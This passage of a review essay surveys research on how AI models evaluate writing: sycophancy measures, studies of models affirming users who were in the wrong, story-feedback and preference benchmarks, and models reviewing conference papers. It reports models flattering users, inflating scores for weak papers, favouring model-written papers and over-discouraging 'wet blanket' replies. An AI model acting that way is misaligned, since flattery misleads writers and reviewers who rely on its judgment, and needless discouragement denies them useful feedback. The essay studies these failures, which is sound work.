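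The researchers' own labels avoid this problem because the researchers judged each reply as a whole. The contrast remains large for GPT-5.4: they found excessive praise in 49.6% of its replies on moral reasoning, 2.8% on arithmetic, 1.0% on chemistry and none on economics. The pattern is much less consistent for Sonnet 4.6. Its rate was 29.6% on moral reasoning and 3.8% on economics, but 17.0% on arithmetic, where answers are as clear as in any other subject. The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so the ranges for moral reasoning and arithmetic overlap. A model can use an answer key to check an engineer's sum, but it must still recognize that the sum is too routine for an engineer to deserve praise.

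In the messages with profound-sounding statements, users said that they had come up with the statement and thought it was profound. These are the two favourable cues that Sharma and colleagues tested, so they may account for some of the excessive praise found in about a quarter of both models' replies.

The results show that these models overpraise moral arguments more than economics answers, but not that the missing answer key is the reason, because the tasks also differ in length, difficulty and what the user says about the work. A better test would be to give a model the same moral arguments with and without the benchmark's rubric. If the rubric reduced the excessive praise, the lack of a clear standard would be a more convincing explanation.

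### Why one overall score did worse

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which GPT-5.4 read the whole exchange and scored the reply from 1 (extremely sycophantic) to 5 (well calibrated), using a rubric that described each level in several lines. They compared the methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that, given one random reply that people called excessive and one that they called appropriate, a method rates the first as more excessive, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

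| Method | AUROC, researchers' labels | AUROC, teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from GPT-5.4 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Full SyPr measure | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The comparison favours the full measure because the benchmark supplies it with the quality of each contribution, which the judge has to infer. The researchers also fitted the measure to some of their own labels and tested it on others, but didn't fit the judge to any. Observed praise alone, a simple count that uses no information about quality or expected ability, still beat the overall score. It accounts for about two-thirds of the full measure's advantage over the judge on the researchers' labels and about two-fifths on the teachers' labels, so adjusting for quality and expectations mattered more for the teachers' labels.

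The count may do better because it relies on narrower judgments. A model can decide whether a sentence praises the user's argument, and how strongly, from that sentence alone. To give an overall score, it has to find the praise, judge the contribution, guess what this user could normally manage and weigh all three. The rubric's second-lowest level also mixed two faults, inflated praise and praise used to avoid necessary criticism, whereas the people had judged only whether the praise was excessive. A five-point scale also produces many ties. The researchers didn't test a judge with narrower questions, so they can't say which problem mattered most.

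Using the full measure means accepting its assumptions about how much praise is appropriate. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that no threshold is universally correct, and they designed the constants so that others could refit them for another culture or setting. Some of the estimates of expected ability are also questionable. For the profound-sounding statements, GPT-5.4 put a five-year-old's expected ability at 0.55 or higher, while the researchers had put it at 0.10.

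The tests used short exchanges, and applying the measure to full drafts would raise another problem. The measure counts only praise, so a three-page critique of a novel chapter could score high for a dozen mild compliments even if it also stated every serious fault.

### Why people keep using models that flatter them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, found that flattery made people trust a model more, so developers lack one strong reason to remove it. The study looked at personal conduct, not written work, but it is good evidence about how people respond to approval from a model.

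The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes an exchange in which someone asked about leaving rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

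The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical model. Participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and, in the two experiments where the researchers report the percentage, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

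Talking to the affirming model in the live chats also made people feel 25% more in the right about their conflict and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't significantly reduce its influence. Participants often described affirming models as "objective" or "honest", which suggests that they mistook approval for independent judgment. Writers might make the same mistake about praise for a draft, but this study doesn't show that they do.

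These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and, as Cheng and colleagues note, had no neutral condition. So the results show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not that they want more flattery than an ordinary assistant gives. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise missed warmth when it was absent but didn't clearly reward extra flattery. A developer that makes its model more candid may therefore lose some users' approval, even if making it more flattering would gain little. Training on users' preferences could then reinforce flattery.

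### What Anthropic measures in its own models

Some developers test for flattery themselves. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models and reported some concern about harms from misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Anthropic later analysed a million conversations with Claude and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of the ones about relationships.

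Those figures come from real users, unlike the invented ones in SyPr, but they cover advice about life decisions and a broader kind of sycophancy than excessive praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted the prompt for their overall judge from Anthropic's study. That judge's AUROC of 0.700 is a reason to treat 9% as a rough estimate, though it isn't an error rate for Anthropic's figures because the two studies measured different things.

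Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to Sonnet 4.6, includes a broader set of safety tests. In Anthropic's main method for such tests, summarised in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, one model probes another in about 2,300 simulated sessions while a third scores the behaviour on roughly 30 qualities. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, increased slightly.

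Reporting both changes is useful because a test of excessive praise alone would miss the second one. SyPr treats too little praise as zero excess, so a model that never praised anything would get a perfect score. A lower score for Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6 could mean that Sonnet 5 had stopped overrating weak essays, or that it had stopped telling authors which parts of a good essay to keep.

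## Feedback on short stories and the choice of the better story

A test needs some works that deserve criticism and some that don't to catch both undeserved praise and needless criticism. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues built such a test in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), using 326 very short stories, including everyday anecdotes and fables. They added known flaws to the stories and asked eight models for feedback on both the flawed and original versions.

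The researchers made three damaged copies of each story. In one anecdote, a family on vacation in Italy wants a group photograph, a stranger agrees to take it, and it becomes their favourite picture of the trip. For the first copy, a translation program turned the story into German and back ten times, which changed "They obliged" to "You hesitated". For the second, the researchers swapped two neighbouring sentences, so the picture became the family's favourite before the stranger agreed to take it. For the third, they deleted a random sentence, in this case the family's request to the stranger, which left "They obliged" referring to nobody.

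The strongest of the eight models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models have long since replaced both. Each model received four differently worded requests for feedback, with and without two worked examples. Every request included an instruction to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if the model found no problems.

### True, specific and beside the point

Rashkin and colleagues illustrate good feedback with a story about a character called Tia and a bakery. A sentence is missing, and the story never explains what Tia was relieved to find. The best feedback is to ask what it was. Advice to use more descriptive and colourful language may be sound, but it would suit almost any story. Advice to describe Tia's reaction concerns this story and might improve it, but a writer could follow both suggestions and still leave readers confused.

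The researchers therefore scored several qualities separately. They trained 64 people to rate 1,920 pieces of feedback, with three people rating each piece. The raters wrote their own advice before they saw the model's, which made them read the story closely. They then judged whether the model's suggestions were correct, whether they were specific to the story, and whether at least one would fix its biggest problem. For damaged stories, they also saw the original and judged whether the suggestions matched what had changed. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a partly correct list of suggestions scores 0.5.

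| Model | Correct | Specific to the story | Fixes the biggest problem | Matches the planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| BLOOMZ 176B | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Apart from BLOOMZ, an older open model, these models wrote specific and mostly correct suggestions but were less reliable at finding what mattered most. The third column somewhat understates their ability to do this, because the researchers recorded a 0 when raters saw no big problem in a story, as if the feedback had missed one. The table also leaves out replies that only called the story perfect, which made up about a fifth of GPT-4's replies but a twentieth of Gemini's. GPT-4's lead may therefore come partly from leaving out the stories on which it made no suggestion.

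One of the paper's sample replies shows that a model can notice something is wrong with a story but misidentify the fault. In the story, a fable, a lynx catches a bat and refuses to spare him because she is the enemy of all birds. Later "yet another lynx" catches him and says she is the enemy of all mice. The bat replies that he is a bird and escapes "once again", but the story never tells how he escaped the first time. The model missed this gap and complained instead that the lynx contradicts itself about its prey. There are two lynxes, and their different enemies are the point of the fable, so a writer who took the advice would spoil the joke and still leave the first escape unexplained.

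The models were worse at identifying missing and misplaced sentences than bad wording. Their suggestions matched the planted fault with a score of 0.58 for the translated stories, 0.38 for those with misplaced sentences and 0.37 for those with a deletion. Ten rounds of translation can introduce several errors, which gives a model more chances to identify one. Deleting a random sentence may sometimes do little harm, and then a model is right to comment on something else. Still, Litvak found the same weakness in research papers, where the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

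The models also commented more than the human raters did on style and on material to add or remove. Some models called a story unrealistic because its animals talked. The raters more often wrote that a story had no problems, or mentioned spelling, grammar and coherence. Rashkin and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments into these categories, and its labels matched one researcher's in 84% of the cases she checked.

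### Knowing when to criticise

Three-quarters of the stories were damaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be wrong 75% of the time. When the models called a story perfect, GPT-3.5 was wrong 71% of the time and GPT-4 60%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 48%. These figures, combined with how often each model called a story perfect, imply roughly the following rates.

| Model | Original stories called perfect | Damaged stories called perfect |
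|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 4% |

GPT-3.5 called damaged stories perfect almost as often as sound ones, so its praise was nearly useless for telling them apart. Gemini's praise was rarer and more informative, but it suggested changes to about 85% of the originals. Those suggestions may be reasonable, since an undamaged story can still be improved. However, raters judged suggestions correct less often for the originals (0.63) than for any kind of damaged story (0.67 to 0.77). None of the prompts mentioned an author or what the author hoped to hear, so when a model praised a damaged story, it probably missed the fault rather than tried to please.

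The wording of the request changed these results. The worst feedback came from a prompt that told the models the text contained one problem and challenged them to find it. That prompt scored 0.44 for fixing the biggest problem, while a plain request for one sentence about the most important problem scored 0.54. Requests for a bulleted list scored higher than both, partly because a list needs only one good item to count as a success.

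When the researchers named six kinds of fault in the request, such as poor coherence or missing information, the feedback's score for matching the planted fault rose from 0.41 to 0.51, but its score for specificity fell from 0.92 to 0.84. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 called 17% of stories perfect when the request named no faults and 57% when it named all six, while GPT-4's rate stayed at 10%. Worked examples didn't help overall, because the models tended to repeat the feedback in them.

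### Two tests of choosing the better story

An author with two drafts may only want to know which is better. Researchers can test whether a model can judge this by giving it pairs of texts with known human preferences and counting how often it agrees with them. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Two such tests reported agreement rates of 73% and 53.9%, which seem to conflict.

The higher figure comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from a shared prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Leading models from OpenAI and DeepSeek scored around 70%, and smaller open models scored 56% to 60%. The researchers also trained small models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and the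 best of these reached 78%.

The lower figure, 53.9%, comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) and is the average of 14 general-purpose models in English and Chinese. The paper's test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 kinds of writing, from fantasy stories to advertising copy and product manuals. The best model in English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7%, so the gap between the best untrained judges on the two tests is about four points, not nineteen.

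The rest of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the pairs. The LitBench stories were all written by Reddit users and include clear failures. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the losing stories were often dry or confusing. One short science-fiction story, for example, had too many characters to follow. The winners tended to have a twist or a good joke. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models write all their texts, then discarded about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. The remaining texts were all competent, so choosing between them is harder for a judge that mainly detects mistakes.

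LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench also measured preference differently. In LitBench, the winning story's lead had to be at least 25% of its own votes, so a story with 14 votes could beat one with 10. The winner also had to be the later of the two, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. Popularity on Reddit still depends on humour and luck as well as quality. For WritingPreferenceBench, trained annotators scored each text from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair counted if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

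Length could have distorted both tests. In Fein and colleagues' original pairs, a judge could have picked the more popular story 65% of the time by always choosing the longer one, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small model they trained without that correction scored only 70% on the balanced test and usually preferred the longer story. Ying and colleagues excluded pairs with large differences in length, but their English winners still varied in length three times as much as the losers, so their control may be looser than they suggest.

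The gap remains when the comparison is limited to stories. On English fiction in WritingPreferenceBench, the 14 models averaged 53%, ranging from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 71% for Doubao-1.5-Pro.

### What an average near 50% conceals

Some individual models did better than chance, although Ying and colleagues describe the models' average as statistically indistinguishable from it. On 1,200 pairs, a model that guessed would almost always score between 47% and 53%, and Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) scored far above that range.

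OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, where guessing would rarely give less than 46%. A score that low means that the model tended to choose the text the annotators liked less, rather than choosing at random. Reversing every choice would have raised its score to 58%.

The scores for single genres are much less certain. Ying and colleagues emphasise differences between genres, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But the published percentages fit totals of only about 25 poems and 23 scripts, so luck alone could move a score by 20 points. The pattern across models is more telling. On the scripts, 13 of the 14 models scored below 50%, which suggests that they share a preference that the annotators did not have.

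Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models, which score replies during training. The best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before it decides, and the researchers conclude that judging style requires such reasoning. However, two other models that also write out their reasoning scored only 50% to 63%, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison group of four models was also weak. One was made for mathematics, and two have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

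By contrast, Fein and colleagues found in LitBench that training judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict lowered the accuracy of the best judges from 78% to 72%. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has picked the right draft. Verdicts were more often correct when the explanation discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

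### How far readers agree

These scores would mean little if human readers had no shared taste. Fein and colleagues cite psychology research from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters, who were not professional writers, agreed much less. When a model had called a story perfect, two raters agreed 58% of the time on whether it was fine as it stood, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.15. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.33 on whether feedback addressed the biggest problem and 0.61 on whether feedback was specific.

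The wording of the question probably explains part of this. Two experienced readers may rank ten stories in nearly the same order and still disagree about whether the fourth needs another draft. People also agree more about narrow features. Spangher and colleagues cite studies in which trained annotators reached chance-corrected agreement of 0.82 on whether a television scene contained parody and 0.72 on the target of a dark joke.

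Raters often disagree with each other, which limits what their agreement with a model can show about its accuracy. They agreed with GPT-4's "perfect" verdicts 57% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. They wanted changes in 42% of the undamaged stories that models had called perfect. GPT-4's praise for stories with a deleted sentence is stronger evidence against the model, because the researchers know what is missing from those stories.

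The same problem limits how high a model can score on tests of preference. Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of picking the story most people would prefer, independently of the other readers. If the correct answer is whatever the majority of three readers picked, a model that always picked the story most people would prefer would score only 78%, and a fourth human reader would score just 61%. These numbers are invented, and Ying and colleagues' one-point rule should have removed many of the pairs that were hardest to separate. But they show why a model that scores 65% on such a test might be doing as well as another human reader, even though the same score would be a failure in arithmetic.

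A model that agrees with ordinary readers may also still disagree with professionals. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' judgments of creative writing matched those of professional writers poorly. A writer who wants votes on Reddit could reasonably use a judge trained on Reddit votes, but a writer submitting to a literary magazine has less reason to trust it.

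### "Better" and "more creative"

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that makes models' stories more predictable also makes the same models favor predictable stories as judges. They found little sign that it does, but they also found that a single word in the question could ruin the models' judgment.

The researchers studied two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. It then learns to imitate example answers, and after that it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred. OLMo-2 also goes through reinforcement learning afterward. At every stage, the researchers showed the model two texts and measured how much probability it gave to "A" and to "B" as the better or more creative one. They repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order and averaged the results.

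Each judge had to pass a competence check before it was used. It compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order, and had to prefer the real story at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Prefers the real story when asked which is "better" | When asked which is "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, after preferred answers | 98% | 47% |
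| OLMo-2, final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after preferred answers (final) | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked for the better story. When asked for the more creative one, both base models passed but all five trained models failed. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A" regardless of which text came first. Zephyr, after its first round of training, did distinguish between the texts, but chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

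The original question contained a mistake ("The more better response"), so the researchers repeated the check with correct grammar on the two models trained only on example answers. Both passed again, at 95% and 97%. "Creative" still failed when the researchers put the question in the models' usual chat format.

Real submissions are not scrambled words, and on pairs of real stories the trained judges' choices under "creative" were more varied and sometimes sensible. The same Zephyr model preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and broke off in mid-sentence, but it also preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153" to one that didn't. When asked which story was "better", the judges picked the one that fitted the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, so that question did not guarantee careful reading. Both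 model families have just seven billion parameters and are years behind current models, so larger judges may not share the problem.

People don't seem to separate "better" from "more creative" so sharply. In a follow-up, the two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each was meant to be less predictable. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs and more creative in six. Four of the pairs compared an ordinary story with one that the model had written with its randomness turned up, and the researchers found the ordinary story better and more creative in all four. In one of the high-randomness stories, a river had vanished centuries ago and then, a paragraph later, had been erased from a map.

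Naming a criterion can therefore lead to worse judgments than asking for general quality, at least with small judges. In WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues told the models to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. Some of the low scores could come from how the models interpreted those words, but the researchers didn't compare this prompt with a plain request for the better text.

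Nik Khah and Bahreini changed only the word and did not test a definition. Researchers usually define creativity as novelty combined with value, and a prompt that said so would give a judge a reason to reject word salad. Whether a definition works may depend on the concept and the model. In Spangher and colleagues' experiments on passing concepts between models, more capable models were better at communicating criteria such as the coherence of a story's invented world, and results were still improving at the largest sizes tested. Results for another 65 of the 1,270 criteria levelled off, many of them tied to a writer's persona or a community's shared jokes. Even GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the models in the main experiment, did not do as well on any of those 65 as models did on simple mechanical rules.

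## Model reviews of research papers

Papers submitted to machine-learning conferences usually come with several expert opinions, unlike most short stories. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), three or four researchers review most papers. Each writes comments and gives a score from 1 to 10, and an area chair then reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR publishes the papers, reviews and decisions on the website OpenReview, even for papers it rejects. NeurIPS and ICML, two other large conferences, mainly publish the reviews of accepted papers, so their public records contain far fewer weak papers.

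The human scores are still a rough standard. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.34 among ICLR reviewers and 0.24 among NeurIPS reviewers. Using the published papers can also mislead, because authors often fix faults after reading the reviews, and a model that reads the revised version can't find those faults.

### GPT-4's comments in 2023

Early evidence suggested that a model's comments on a paper could resemble a human reviewer's. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from the Nature family of journals and 1,709 from ICLR. They used GPT-4 to list the criticisms in each review and match those that made the same point. About 39% of GPT-4's criticisms of an ICLR paper matched one from a given human reviewer, slightly more than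 the 35% overlap between two human reviewers. For the Nature journals, the figures were 31% and 29%. The ICLR overlap fell to about 4% when GPT-4's comments were compared with reviews of other papers, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating stock advice.

The researchers also surveyed 308 scientists who had requested feedback on their own papers, and 57.4% found it helpful or very helpful. Because these scientists volunteered, they may have been unusually open to feedback from a model. Some complained that the comments were vague or barely covered the design of the method. GPT-4 listed reasons to accept and reject each paper but gave no score, so the study couldn't show whether the model would have weighed the faults correctly.

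### Scores in real conference reviews

Conference reviewers have since started using models themselves. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from all three conferences. Their detector uses the frequency of words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favour to estimate how much of a text came from a model. They called a review model-aided if the estimate exceeded 15%, as it did for 26.65% of the reviews at ICLR 2025.

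The two groups may have reviewed different papers, so comparing their average scores could mislead. The researchers therefore looked at 10,945 ICLR papers that had received both kinds of review. For papers without detectable model-written text, the model-aided reviews gave scores 0.24 points higher on average.

The difference appeared mainly in scores for weak papers. The researchers picked one human review of each paper at random, used its score as a rough measure of quality and compared the remaining reviews. When the chosen review gave a 3 or less, model-aided reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews. For medium and good papers, the difference almost disappeared. Leaving out the chosen review meant that one harsh score couldn't both classify a paper as weak and increase the difference.

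*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference at ICLR 2026. An earlier analysis had classified 21% of that year's reviews as written or heavily edited by AI, and these gave scores one point higher on average. Heavy editing implies more reliance on a model than the 15% threshold does, which could explain some of the gap between the two studies. The models had also changed between the studies.

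Both results depend on sorting the reviews correctly. Random sorting errors would mix the two groups and make the difference look smaller than it is. But a detector that relies on vocabulary could exaggerate the difference. If the words that models use more than people do tend to be words of praise, it would misclassify some generous human reviewers as model users.

Selection effects are harder to rule out, because reviewers decide for themselves whether to use a model, and those who do may have less time or be more reluctant to reject a paper. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model can also change its score, or use it only to word a verdict they have already reached.

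Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review papers on its own. It scored ICLR 2025 papers without detectable model-written text 1.62 points higher than human reviewers did, a much larger difference than in the model-aided reviews. Almost all its scores fell between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper. People who use models for reviewing therefore seem to correct much of this leniency or avoid it by scoring the paper themselves.

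GPT-4o was much stricter as an area chair than as a reviewer. The researchers gave it the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for a decision on each. It accepted 44, all of which the conference had also accepted, while the real area chairs had accepted 107. GPT-4o evidently does reject papers when given other reviewers' criticisms, so its high scores as a reviewer may have more to do with how it evaluates a paper than with a general tendency to avoid rejections.

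### Scores from different models

Other experiments show how much the choice of model matters. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 ICLR 2026 submissions before revised versions replaced them. Three models reviewed the originals, using prompts that contained the conference's guidelines.

| Reviewer | Average score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Rank correlation with human scores |
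|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | -0.02 |

All three models were too generous, especially with rejected papers. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 2.1 points above the human average and rejected papers 2.8 points above it. For Llama, the differences were 2.8 and 4.4. GPT-5 still ranked the papers roughly as the human reviewers did, but the other two models' scores were almost useless for telling good papers from bad. The human scores separate accepted from rejected papers most clearly, but the comparison favours them because the area chairs used those scores to decide which papers to accept.

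Some newer models are too strict. Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) gave 898 papers from ICLR 2023, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2022 to 12 models. Llama-3.3-70B scored them 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored papers from both ICLR years about half a point below the human average, and GPT-5.4-mini scored below it for all three conferences.

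A strict model may still fail to pick out the best work. ICLR 2025 had chosen about half of the papers in this sample for talks or other special recognition and rejected about a quarter. Llama-3.3-70B gave 97% of the papers at least an 8, which means "accept" on the ICLR scale, and GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them an 8, so an editor who used 8 as the cut-off would learn almost nothing from either model.

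The best result for model scores comes from Żurawicki and colleagues, who tested five models on 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. GPT-5 agreed with the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.36 for ICLR and 0.26 for NeurIPS. The alphas were 0.32 and 0.22 for OpenReviewer, a much smaller model trained to write reviews, and 0.14 and 0.12 for DeepSeek-V3.

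GPT-5 may have had an unfair advantage, because OpenAI could have included some of these public reviews in its training data. Sharma, Joachims and Dean used GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 in their experiment for this reason. But memory can't fully explain GPT-5's agreement with human reviewers. The reviews of the papers in Fichtl and colleagues' study appeared after GPT-5's release, and its scores still correlated at 0.60 with the human averages.

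Żurawicki and colleagues also found that most models' scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. GPT-5's scores for the same papers agreed reasonably well across two sets of instructions (an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS). For the other four models, agreement was near zero or negative. The same model can therefore seem lenient in one study and well calibrated in another.

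### What the comments leave out

A model can give a paper a reasonable score and still overlook what human reviewers care about. Li, Xiong and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in each review into six topics: novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and everything else. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than the human reviewers did. The seven largest gaps ranged from 13.7 to 20.4 percentage points, and GPT-5-mini had the largest. Several models devoted a larger share than the human reviewers to reproducibility, by as much as 13.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

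The prompt had told the models to assess clarity, so naming a criterion was not enough to make them weigh it as people do. However, these figures are shares, and most of the models wrote two to three times as much as the human reviewers. If a person makes two comments about clarity out of five and a model makes two out of ten, they have criticised clarity equally often, but the model's share is half as large.

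The models may also treat clarity differently when they praise a paper. Teo and colleagues found that three OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini, emphasised clear communication among a paper's strengths about as much as human reviewers. The researchers suggest that busy human reviewers use clarity as a stand-in for quality, because a readable paper takes less effort to assess. If so, the models' lower emphasis on clarity is partly a reasonable difference in priorities. It is still a problem for authors, who need to know whether people will struggle with their writing.

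Models are also weak on novelty. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about a tenth as likely as human reviewers to comment on it. Teo and colleagues, who tested newer models, also found that human reviewers criticised novelty more heavily than the models did. The design of the experiments may partly explain this. Fichtl and colleagues, for example, gave their models no way to search for earlier research, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea is new.

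Other differences are narrower. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models complained especially often about weak comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often complained that authors hadn't analysed how much computation their methods required. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which models were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors had already admitted. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) tests whether prompts that stress experts' concerns bring models closer to human reviewers than ordinary prompts do.

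Fichtl and colleagues also searched the reviews for phrases of approval, such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication", although they hadn't asked the models for a decision on publication. They found at least one in 94% of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews, 42% of Qwen's 50 and 32% of GPT-5's 50, compared with 23% of 192 human reviews.

The difference between GPT-5 and the human reviewers may not mean much. The search also counted "significant contribution", which a reviewer could write while recommending rejection. GPT-5's reviews averaged about 3,400 words and the human ones about 450, so GPT-5 had far more chances to use one of the phrases. But length can't explain Llama's result, because its reviews were the shortest of the three models'.

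### Which papers models favour

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat authors unequally by being more generous to papers that other models wrote. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write rival papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played every role in a simulated review process. The model-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%, with ties in the rest. The average scores were close, at 6.21 for the model-written papers and 5.94 for the human-written ones, but the acceptance threshold was 6, so the simulated conference accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

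The model-written papers had another advantage, because the researchers had asked the model to predict the experiments' results instead of running the experiments. Predicted results can fit a paper's argument more neatly than real ones, so the higher scores don't necessarily come from a preference for machine-written prose.

A second test isolated the writing better. The researchers had a model polish the wording of human-written papers without changing the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that increase may have been deserved if the polished papers were easier to follow.

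Human annotators did not share DeepSeek-R1's preference for model-written papers. They compared 15 of the pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead, and chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. This sample is too small to show that people prefer human-written papers.

Evidence from real conferences is weaker. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean compared reviews of the same paper, they found that model-aided reviews raised the scores of model-aided papers by 0.10 points more than those of other papers, which was not statistically significant. The difference was about 0.38 points before they made this comparison. Weak papers were more likely to contain model-written text, and model-aided reviews were kinder to weak papers in general. These papers were mostly the work of people who had used a model for some of the text, and people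 also had the final say on the scores, so the results don't rule out a bias when models both write and review the papers.

A preference for longer papers can't explain DeepSeek-R1's choices, because the model-written papers were shorter than the human-written ones. They also had shorter sentences and paragraphs. Length could still have an effect, since the papers differed in many other ways. A direct test would compare full papers with shortened versions that keep the same argument and results.

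Researchers can't use the public reviews to tell whether a model would favour a paper from a famous university, because ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML hide authors' names and institutions from reviewers. Testing this would require giving a model copies of the same paper with different institutions on the title page, as in the cue pairs used to study feedback on school essays.

Li, Gu and colleagues also found signs of a bias against critical research. Human-written papers whose abstracts had more words about risks, bias or limitations tended to score lower. The researchers let a model revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews and then resubmitted them. After five rounds, 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't passed, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024. This is only a handful of papers, but an author whose work exposes a weakness in AI systems has some reason to distrust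 a low score from a model.

### Using the comments without the score

Model reviews are most useful for finding possible faults. In Fichtl and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised in the ICLR papers, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those that the other reviewers had raised. GPT-5 identified 46% of the weaknesses classified as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones.

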